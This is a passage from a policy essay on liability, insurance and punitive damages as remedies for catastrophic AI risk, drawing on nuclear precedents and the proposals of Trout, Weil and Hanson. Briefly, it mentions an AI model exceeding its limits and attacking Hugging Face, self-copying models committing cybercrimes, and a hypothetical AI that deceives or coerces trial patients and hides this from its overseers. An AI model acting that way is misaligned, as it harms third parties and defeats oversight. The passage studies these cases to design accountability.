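Given the reported revenue, sales already lost are not a convincing explanation either. OpenAI's reputation with prospective investors could still have mattered. It was seeking $30 billion and preparing to list its shares, and another serious attack during those talks might have cost it far more than a two-week delay.

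Officials were a third source of pressure. A company that expects regulation may slow down to show that it can be trusted, or to influence the rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. The FTC's inquiry was under way by the first pause, though it is unclear how much OpenAI knew about it.

The companies also had reasons of their own to act. SGGP notes that the July incident affected part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A model that exceeds its limits can damage the developer's systems and spoil its experiments, and businesses will not want to give such a model access to their accounts. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have been partly a decision about quality, like a car maker's response to brakes that fail in testing. The companies' leaders may also simply have been alarmed.

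Reputation, expected regulation and the companies' own concern could each explain a pause soon after an alarming incident, so the timing doesn't show which of them caused it. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't help, because both faced all three pressures at once. A developer that kept a similar incident secret would be more informative, because it would have no public reaction to fear unless the news got out. Internal emails might also settle the question, and the lawsuits could uncover them if they reach discovery.

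Whatever the mix of motives, OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed. It said in September it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after California sued.

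## Nuclear power: liability for accidents no company can pay for

OpenAI could probably have paid for all the damage at Hugging Face out of a few days' revenue, but a nuclear meltdown can cost more than the reactor's operator is worth. Since the 1950s, governments have had to decide who pays the rest. Their decisions are the main precedent for insuring AI developers against catastrophe.

### Why companies neglect harm they cannot pay for

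The standard analysis of injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, trace the idea to slightly earlier work, including a 1983 article on the "disappearing defendant". They distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who escape detection, two problems that economists had treated as one. An AI developer could present both, since its part in an attack may stay hidden for months.

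Suppose a company spends x a year on care, p(x) is the yearly chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H is the harm. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will choose x to minimise

x + p(x)·H.

A company with assets A cannot lose more than A, so it minimises

x + p(x)·min(H, A).

Suppose a safety measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident from 0.1% to 0.05%. This reduces society's expected losses by $500 million a year (0.05% of $1 trillion), so the measure is worth buying. But a company worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so the measure reduces its expected losses by just $50 million a year, and the company would not buy it. The company would need assets of $600 billion to break even.

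That calculation assumes strict liability. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that a negligence rule gives such a company different incentives. If a court would accept the $300 million measure as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing even if the accident happens. Buying it removes the whole 0.1% risk of losing the company's assets, so the break-even point falls to $300 billion. The company worth $100 billion still wouldn't buy the measure, because it would avoid only $100 million in expected losses.

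MacMinn also notes that Shavell treated care as something other than money, such as attention. Victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on care, so care is slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. But this saving hardly matters when accidents are rare. In the example, it is 0.05% of $300 million, or $150,000 a year.

Two common remedies are to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives if insurers can see how careful a company is, because they can then charge a lower premium to a company that reduces its risk. If insurers cannot see this, compulsory insurance tends to weaken incentives, because the company pays the same premium whatever it does and the insurer bears losses that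 the company would otherwise have tried to avoid.

The amount of cover matters too. The table shows how much the $300 million measure is worth to companies with different amounts at stake, if insurers see the measure and price it correctly.

| At stake in an accident | Yearly gain from the measure | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of assets | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion of assets and $20 billion of insurance | $60 million | No |
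| $600 billion of assets and insurance | $300 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion of assets and insurance | $500 million | Yes |

Private insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Private insurance can make a developer pay for a large accident, but it does little to deter the developer from risking one fifty times larger.

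### How the Price-Anderson Act works

American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors in the early years of nuclear power because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, limited what they could owe. Under the current rules, money for the public comes from four places in turn:

1. **Private insurance.** The owner of a large plant pays a yearly premium for $500 million of cover against harm to the public. The figure was $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* specifies that the cover is for each site, so a plant with three reactors needs only one policy.
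2. **The other reactors.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor of 100 megawatts or more pays an equal share of the excess. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor and the number of reactors at 95, which makes a pool of about $15 billion.
3. **Nobody, above the cap.** The operators' liability ends where the pool does. With a surcharge of up to 5% for legal costs, the total comes to more than $16 billion, the figure in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
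4. **Congress, if it chooses.** The Act commits Congress to consider whether victims need more, but does not promise them any particular sum.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Private insurers pay $500 million, and reactor operators pay the remaining $9.5 billion, which is $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A careless operator whose reactor melts down therefore pays no more per reactor than any other operator. It also loses its plant, but it pays for only about 1% of the harm to the public that insurance doesn't cover.

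Reactor owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and in instalments. When the maximum share was $121 million, the limit was about $19 million a year, according to an older Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, so full payment would have taken more than six years. Once claims use up 15% of the money, a federal court decides which victims are paid first.

Congress added the pool in 1975. Before that, the federal government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and it still does so for small reactors. The pool moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry without requiring any one company to insure the whole risk.

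Only the first layer of insurance has been tested in the United States. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* identifies the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as the only one that led to large payments to the public under the Act. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families almost at once and eventually paid about $71 million, far too little to require contributions from the owners of other reactors.

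### Fukushima: liability without a limit

Japan's 1961 compensation law makes the operator of a reactor liable without limit for the nuclear damage it causes, even if it was not careless. The law required the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to have ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at 2011 exchange rates) of insurance or other security for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. It exempts operators in exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government did not apply the exemption after an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns in March 2011.

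In December 2016, Japan's industry ministry put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at about ¥21.5 trillion, then nearly $190 billion. Compensation to victims accounted for ¥7.9 trillion, and most of the rest was for decommissioning the reactors and cleaning up the land. The compensation alone was about 66 times the required security and three times TEPCO's pre-accident net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion.

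TEPCO survived because the state supplied the money. A public body set up in 2011 began passing it funds to pay victims, and by the end of 2016 the government had raised the limit on this support to ¥13.5 trillion. The state also bought control of TEPCO in 2012 for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO is supposed to repay the compensation money over several decades with help from Japan's other nuclear operators, an arrangement much like the American pool but created after the accident.

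The comparison suggests that removing a liability cap is not enough to make companies careful. In 2008, TEPCO's own calculations showed that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant. Managers asked for more study and did not build higher defences. Kierans and colleagues cite research that describes "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the disaster. Shavell's model predicts that unlimited liability will do little here, because a company with ¥2.5 trillion of assets cannot pay more than that, whatever the law says. TEPCO's managers may also have expected the state to rescue a company that supplied Tokyo's electricity.

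Suing managers personally had the same limit. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, a sum no individual could afford. A higher court overturned the order in 2025.

### Did insurers make American reactors safer?

The best evidence that insurers made nuclear plants safer comes from inspections. American Nuclear Insurers, the group of companies that provides the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. It uses their findings to set an "engineering rating factor" that can raise a plant's premium. Trout (2025) reports that this factor correlates with the regulator's own findings and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body. The insurers can evidently recognise a badly run plant, but the correlation doesn't show that higher premiums led operators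 to run their plants better.

Three Mile Island is a counterexample, because its owners had this insurance before the accident. Afterward, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to the institute to buy this insurer's coverage, and the institute's inspections influence the operator's premiums. The institute once gave the regulator damaging information about a plant owner, which led to the removal of two of the company's senior executives.

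Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation and evidence that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside investors. He also notes that the 1975 pool made every operator liable for the others' accidents, but that this was not enough to make them police each other. They began to do so only after a disaster had occurred and they had started paying premiums in advance.

However, the mutual mainly insures operators' own plants and lost output, so its members were protecting their own property as well as their neighbours. The government also tightened its regulation of reactors after Three Mile Island, and nobody can observe how safe the plants would have become with that regulation but without the insurers.

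Insurers have a better record of estimating the danger. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers were allowing for a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. An official study in 1975 had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer. But insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, so the figure implied by their premiums may have been closer partly because they were cautious.

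### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that its liability cap lets operators leave part of the cost of nuclear power to the public. This subsidy is roughly the yearly chance of an accident multiplied by the damage above the cap. A $200 billion accident would exceed the cap by about $184 billion. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the cap is worth $1.8 million a year per reactor, and if the chance is 1 in 1,000, $184 million. Estimates of the subsidy therefore depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows well.

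The calculation also assumes that operators would pay the full $200 billion without the cap, but Fukushima showed that they couldn't. If an operator were worth $10 billion, victims could collect at most $10 billion from it under unlimited liability, compared with $16 billion from the pool under the American scheme. Unlimited liability could give victims more only if the operator were worth more than $16 billion.

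The cap still benefits the operator. The operator's share of the pool might be a few hundred million dollars, when it could otherwise have lost all $10 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission indemnifies operators against awards above the limit, so they need not fear losing the rest in a lawsuit. Victims therefore receive more under the Act than they would from an uncapped bankruptcy, but a wealthy operator has less reason to prevent the accident, and regulators have to make up for that weaker incentive.

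Kierans and colleagues propose copying this exchange for AI, with a federal body certifying developers' safety practices. They regard the Act as evidence that offering liability caps can lead companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily, but concede that a cap does not limit the harm itself. A developer that earned a cap through good documentation alone would have less to lose from a catastrophe, so certification would have to depend on actual safety.

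### The state as insurer of last resort

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government indemnifies developers and charges them a fee for each large training run, so that they pay for catastrophic risk before any catastrophe. In the earlier example, a developer with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would pay $1 billion a year. The $300 million safety measure would cut that fee by $500 million, so the developer would buy it even with assets of only $100 billion.

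The fee works because it collects many small payments while the company is solvent, instead of seeking one enormous payment after the company is bankrupt. It would also apply to a model that its developer never sells, which matters if the greatest advantage comes from internal use. Trout accepts that no government could compensate anyone after human extinction. For a risk like that, the fee is effectively a tax on creating the risk, and he would spend the money on preventing it.

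Trout criticises the American nuclear programme for setting its indemnity fees by a plant's maximum power output. Such a fee gives the operator a reason to build a smaller reactor but no reason to run it more safely. For AI, he would instead base the fee on surveys of experts, including the developers' own. The experts would estimate, for example, how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a certain time.

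Developers have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout's answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method invented by the psychologist Drazen Prelec. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score for choosing answer k is

ln(share who chose k / average predicted share for k),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of experts call a disaster likely when respondents had predicted 20%, everyone who gave that answer scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Answers that are more common than expected earn money. In theory, honesty is then the best policy for each expert who believes that most others are being honest.

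To keep developers from lowering their own fees, Trout suggests leaving a company's answers out when calculating what it owes. He would also make sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and fine anyone who colludes.

Some of the fees would pay for safety research through quadratic funding, a way of matching private contributions. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards research that several companies find useful, but it also gives a company an incentive to disguise its contribution as several.

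The scheme's weak point is the estimate of risk. The truth serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, so experts who all share a mistaken belief will still score well. Trout says both mechanisms need more testing, but he prefers them to punitive damages after near misses because he thinks such damages would lead to more litigation and give developers a less precise signal about what to fix.

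### When private insurers regulate well

In his 2025 article, Trout asks when buying private insurance reduces harm, given that it also protects companies from the consequences of carelessness. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products, but says the company did not fund the research.

He finds that insurers do most to prevent losses when they write a few large policies for a few large companies. According to industry insiders, policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. Insurers also work harder at prevention when a single accident could ruin them, because they cannot wait for claims to correct their premiums. Specialists do more to prevent losses than general insurers, and mutuals do more still, since the policyholders own the insurer that monitors them.

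Competition can discourage insurers from funding safety research, because a rival may use the results to offer the same customer a lower price. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit of its own research, but under a negligence rule it may prefer not to discover better precautions, because they could raise the standard of care that courts expect from all its customers. Clear, strict liability removes this incentive. It also leaves insurers less room to reduce claims by improving a company's legal defence, as some cyber insurers have done by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings secret.

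By these standards, insurance is most useful against catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Trout gave this example seven months before the Hugging Face attack.

Trout expected to find that AI developers were judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe, but he mostly found that they were not. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all survive a $20 billion bill, though many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion. At the valuation OpenAI was seeking by September 2026, the same bill would be less than 2% of its value. But a company cannot pay victims with its valuation, and investors might withdraw just when it needed their money. Trout's conclusion is also about a $20 billion accident,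 a figure he chose as the limit of private insurance. Most of the companies on his list could not pay for a $1 trillion accident.

He concludes that racing, overconfidence and too little shared safety research are bigger problems than unpaid damages. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

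Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for only a few leading developers and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need a minimum of about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, without the usual exclusions. He would forbid developers to use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive has no independent reason to restrain its parent. The developers could form a mutual insurer, and if they failed to agree, the government could make insurers set up a joint body like American Nuclear Insurers.

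A $2 billion policy would barely change the calculation at the start of this section. Halving a 0.1% risk cuts the insurer's expected payout by 0.05% of $2 billion, or $1 million a year, which is trivial next to a $300 million safety measure. The policy can make a developer safer only if the insurer does more than adjust the price, for example by inspecting the developer's work, requiring certain precautions as a condition of cover or paying for research. Trout's case relies mainly on these measures, so the proposal is closer to private regulation than to a way of making developers pay for catastrophes.

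### What AI insurance covers

Ordinary business insurance already covers some AI accidents, often without mentioning AI. A technology company's professional liability policy might pay if its AI agent gives a customer bad information, and a general liability policy might pay if the agent is part of a machine that injures someone. Brokers told Trout they expected existing policies to cover most of the harms seen by late 2025, such as invented answers and copyright violations. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

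Insurers had begun to close this gap. At the end of 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was introducing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Several large insurers had also warned about "silent AI", AI risks they covered but had not priced. After similar surprises with cyberattacks in the 2010s, insurers excluded cyber risk from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for it.

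Start-ups including Armilla, Testudo and Trout's own employer now also offer separate cover for AI, as do the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. These products cover small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers. This is the kind of cover most businesses find useful, especially when their contracts with AI developers leave them to pay for the damage.

Existing insurance is little help with catastrophes, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer will pay for one event. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI accidents. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and hardly anyone to offer much more than $500 million voluntarily. At 10%,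 the $2 billion policy he recommends would cost a developer $200 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act and California's frontier AI transparency law both define catastrophic harms from AI, but neither requires developers to insure against them. Trout's compulsory insurance and his government scheme remain proposals.

### Insuring against a jump

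The nuclear pool works partly because it has 95 members with broadly similar reactors. Five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each to raise the same $15 billion, and $200 billion each to cover a $1 trillion accident.

Pooling also helps less when members are likely to have accidents for the same reason. If n members have equally variable losses and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average loss, as a fraction of one member's variance, is

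1/n + (1 − 1/n)·ρ.

With 95 independent reactors, the variance of the average loss is about 1% of the variance of a single reactor's loss, so the average is very predictable. With five independent AI developers the figure is 20%, and if the correlation between their losses is 0.5, it rises to 60%. AI developers train their models in similar ways and test them for similar skills, and the breaches during both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 suggest that the correlation is well above zero.

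If a pool collects money only after an accident, the accident may also leave its members less able to pay. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima, so the operators that had to help TEPCO were losing income from their own plants. An AI disaster might lead governments to halt the most capable models everywhere, and companies that had promised $3 billion each might then have trouble paying. Collecting the money in advance avoids this problem.

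A sudden jump would make all of this harder. The company that made it would no longer resemble the other members, and rivals several years behind would be guaranteeing a system they could neither build nor inspect. Past claims would also be of little use in estimating the risk from a model that can do things no earlier model could. Trout's government scheme has a similar difficulty. He suggests surveying experts about once a year and tying the fee to computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method produced a leap between surveys, the developer would keep paying the old rate until officials noticed how much difference the method had made.

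Trout replies that insurers often price disasters without a long record of losses. They use physical models of hurricanes, simulated terrorist attacks and maps of how computer networks depend on each other. Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from and still estimated the risk more accurately than the government's experts. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums that year.

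This record is good for dangers that insurers had anticipated, but Trout's own case studies show how badly they can do with dangers they had not. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped well with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily.

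If progress is rapid but continuous, many new dangers would appear first in a weaker form that insurers could study. The Hugging Face attack was a damaging warning of this kind, and any insurer can now ask how a developer isolates its tests. A jump removes some of these warnings. Inspections might still catch a dangerous ability before release, but only if the inspectors know what to look for and can examine a model while it is in internal use.

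The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one even now, given insurers' difficulties with cybersecurity. Trout concedes that insurers may have to base prices on crude measures, such as the size of a company's operations, but argues that this would at least discourage developers from deploying too much too quickly. Such pricing would have a similar flaw to the one he had found in the nuclear fees a year earlier, because a company could lower its price by being smaller but not by being more careful.

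Insurers who cannot judge a risk can refuse to cover it, as many did with terrorism after 2001. If the law required developers to have insurance before training a frontier model, a refusal would stop the training. Trout calls that outcome a pyrrhic victory. To avoid it, he proposes that the government force insurers to offer cover if developers cannot form a mutual. Someone more worried about a sudden jump in capabilities might want to leave insurers free to refuse, since a refusal would stop the training before an accident happened.

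## Punitive damages for near misses: a proposal to reach uninsurable harm

Gabriel Weil would let insurers refuse to cover AI systems. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that a developer should deploy a dangerous system only if an insurer will sell it an affordable policy or its investors will put up the money instead. But private insurance can cover only tens of billions of dollars, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents, so that developers pay for the catastrophes they risk while they still can.

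### Three changes to the law

Weil's law paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* sets out the full scheme, which begins with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took care. He prefers this rule because courts consider only a narrow question in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether she was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether she could have taken a smaller car. Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that a court would likewise ask whether a developer had skipped a recognised precaution, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability for training as well as deployment would also cover internal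 use, which product liability does not.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that grows with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A regulator would decide how much cover each model needs, rather than approve or reject it. Weil puts the largest policies now available at about $10 billion and would initially treat any harm above that as uninsurable. If a developer bought $100 billion of cover, the threshold would rise to $100 billion, and ordinary compensation would apply to any harm below it.

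Punitive damages would address uninsurable harm. They would apply after a near miss, an incident that causes limited, payable harm but reveals a risk of much greater harm. Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the patients, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The system happened to reveal its dishonesty in one drug trial, but the developer could not have known that the failure would do so little harm.

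### How the formula divides the bill

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for S, the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, such as the $2 billion in the drug trial.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
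- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they cut it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harm.

Suppose N is $500 million and an AI agent costs a hospital and a shop $5 million each. The agent lied to the hospital about its own actions, and precautions against lying would also have made a catastrophe much less likely, so the elasticity for that harm is 0.9. The shop received wrong invoices because of an ordinary software fault, for which the elasticity is 0.1. The average elasticity is 0.5, so the hospital gets 500 × ½ × (0.9/0.5) = $450 million and the shop gets $50 million.

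If the developer had fixed the invoices and nothing else, the hospital would have received the whole $500 million. The developer would have avoided compensating the shop but would still have owed the same punitive damages. Under the formula, it can lower those only by reducing the catastrophic risk or by preventing every injury that could lead to a lawsuit.

### When near misses are rare

A developer pays these damages only if a near miss happens, so the amount has to reflect how likely a near miss is. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument about injurers who sometimes escape detection. If a company has to pay for only one accident in ten, it should pay ten times the harm when it does.

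If a developer's conduct has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $500 million. If a related near miss has a 5% chance of occurring, the punitive damages for it must be $10 billion, because 5% of $10 billion is $500 million. If the chance is only 0.1%, the damages must be $500 billion.

Weil calculates the drug-trial award without this step. If the failed trial had only a 5% chance of happening, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $100 million, a twentieth of the harm it risked. The formula corrects for this if CT means the harm expected in advance. CT is then 5% of $10 million, or $500,000, and the awards add up to $40 billion. But Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would bring the total back to $2 billion.

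If near misses are rare enough, the damages needed exceed what a developer can pay, and the judgment-proof problem returns. The table shows the damages needed to cover the $500 million and what a developer with $100 billion would expect to pay.

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 5% | $10 billion | $500 million |
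| 0.5% | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | $500 billion | $100 million |
| 0.01% | $5 trillion | $10 million |

For this developer, the remedy is fully effective only if the chance of a near miss is at least 0.5%. Below that, the expected payment falls in proportion to the chance.

More discontinuous progress would tend to move developers down the table. A jump in capabilities skips the weaker models whose attacks would have failed and left victims able to sue, so the first model to attempt an attack may also be the first that can succeed.

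Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that if some uninsurable risks are unlikely to produce warning shots, "this indirect liability mechanism would not work to mitigate them". Developers and insurers who are confident of avoiding a near miss could then rationally take too much risk. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but told AXRP that he does not know how likely the different kinds of harm are.

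He does give reasons to expect near misses even from very capable systems. A system with narrow or short-term goals may not try to avoid being caught afterwards, and one with broader goals may act too early and fail. Even if one system would give no warning, he argues, a slightly different one probably would, so the developer still has reason to be careful. That last argument depends on capabilities advancing gradually, because after a jump nobody has built the slightly weaker model that might behave much like the new one.

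Events in 2025 and 2026 suit Weil's proposal fairly well. Progress was fast without a ten-year jump, and AI agents caused several incidents that their developers could pay for.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

Under current American law, a plaintiff usually must show malice or recklessness to win punitive damages. Weil wants to drop this requirement, since compensation can fall short of the expected harm even when a developer meant no harm. He thinks state courts have the power to make this change, but it would be hard to confine to AI.

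The Due Process Clause of the U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would survive. If the compensation is already substantial, the limit may be even lower. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation.

The reasoning in the case is as much a problem for Weil as the ratio. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly because State Farm's misconduct was hidden and would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Polinsky and Shavell recommend raising damages in this way when injurers rarely have to pay, and a rare near miss requires the same adjustment. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the Utah court's reasons had no bearing on whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm.

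Four years later, in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court considered a punitive award of $79.5 million to a smoker's widow whose compensation was about $800,000. It held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the jury may still consider harm the conduct could have caused, but only to the plaintiff.

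This rule would remove almost all of the damages Weil wants to collect. Suppose a patient in the drug trial also faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. At $10 million for a life, roughly the value American regulators use, her own expected loss is $100. If N is $500 million and she is one of a hundred equally injured patients, she would receive $5 million under Weil's formula.

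An older case, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), helps Weil more. TXO had knowingly made a worthless claim to another company's oil and gas rights. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, about 526 times the $19,000 in actual damages. The law firm Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* quotes the Court's example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. He deserves more than a $10 penalty because he could have killed someone. Weil's near misses resemble the gunman's, but TXO acted in bad faith, and Weil wants to reach developers who did not.

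Weil replies that a statute could solve part of the problem. The Court's limits rest partly on a defendant's right to fair notice of how severe a penalty may be, and a statute would give AI companies that notice before they train a model. It could also set large civil penalties for the same conduct, which would help because the Court compares punitive damages with them. Neither step would clearly overcome the objection to punishing harm to people outside the case. A legislature might avoid that objection by charging developers a fee for risk, but that fee would be closer to Trout's government scheme than to a lawsuit.

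### Asking a jury for a probability

Even if the law changed, a jury would have to estimate N. Trout expects courts to improvise widely varying figures that leave out much of what experts know. He also doubts that anyone can easily identify the small harms that accompany uninsurable risks, and suspects that developers may find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of a near miss, lawyers who persuade the jury that the risk of catastrophe was 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100,000 cut the award from $10 billion to $1 billion without making any model safer.

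Weil wants evaluators to use one set of tests to estimate how likely a model is to be capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and another to estimate how likely it is to do so if it can. If these are 1% and 0.1%, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000. Adding up the expected harm from every scenario tested gives a minimum for N, since the testers will have missed some scenarios. They would probably miss more after a jump in capabilities, when the model can do things nobody thought to test.

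The jury would also have to avoid hindsight, because Weil defines N as what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or deployed the model. The near miss can help the jury work out what the developer should have known, but the jury should not raise its estimate just because something went wrong.

Weil also defends juries by pointing out that every policy that limits AI risk relies on an estimate of that risk, and that a regulator has to make its estimate before anything has failed. He adds that juries need not be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average.

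The second argument fails for very large awards. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $200 billion. A developer with $100 billion would pay $50 billion on average, half the correct amount, because it can pay only $100 billion when a jury awards $200 billion.

Existing law also limits damages for death. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can recover the value of the person's life to that person. Weil notes that, applied strictly, this rule would set the damages for sudden, painless human extinction at zero. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

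### Removing the warning without removing the danger

A developer could learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger. His main defence against it is the elasticity weight, which directs punitive damages towards injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, such as those caused by deception.

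The defence fails when a developer prevents near misses so well that it can no longer pay the damages for the ones that remain. Suppose it cuts the chance of a near miss from 5% to 0.1%, the risk of catastrophe stays the same, and courts raise the award from $10 billion to $500 billion. A developer with unlimited money gains nothing, because its expected payment is still $500 million. A developer with only $100 billion can't pay the full award, so its expected payment falls from $500 million to $100 million.

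Concealment has the same effect, and larger awards give developers more reason to conceal incidents. If OpenAI could have owed billions of dollars for each loss of control it reportedly kept private, it would have had far more to lose by investigating and reporting those incidents. The damages would therefore have to come with a rule requiring developers to report incidents.

### Harm that no lawsuit can reach

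Some harms are too remote from their causes for any court to assign liability. Weil's example is Meta publishing the weights of Llama 4. If a terrorist group used the model to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But Chinese developers might learn enough from the model to approach the frontier, OpenAI might hurry in response, and its next system might hurt someone. No court would hold Meta responsible for that injury. Weil thinks election interference and political disinformation are also unlikely to lead to successful claims.

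Developers abroad may have few assets in the country where the injury happens. Strict rules in one country could also lead companies to move their work elsewhere. Weil suggests treaties under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but admits these may not be feasible.

Governments are even harder to deter with damages, because people can usually sue a government only if it consents. Even with consent, Weil doubts that damages would influence officials, who respond more to political pressure than to costs that taxpayers bear. His scheme would therefore do little if a state took over its leading AI companies, which an especially large jump in capabilities might give it good reason to do.

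### Hanson's "foom liability"

Robin Hanson proposed a simpler version before Weil in the blog post *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself suddenly and escapes control. Hanson thinks this is unlikely in the near future, and he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if he was wrong and do little harm otherwise.

His scheme also uses strict liability and compulsory insurance, but it has no estimate of the catastrophe's probability. The damages are

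D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. Here N is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
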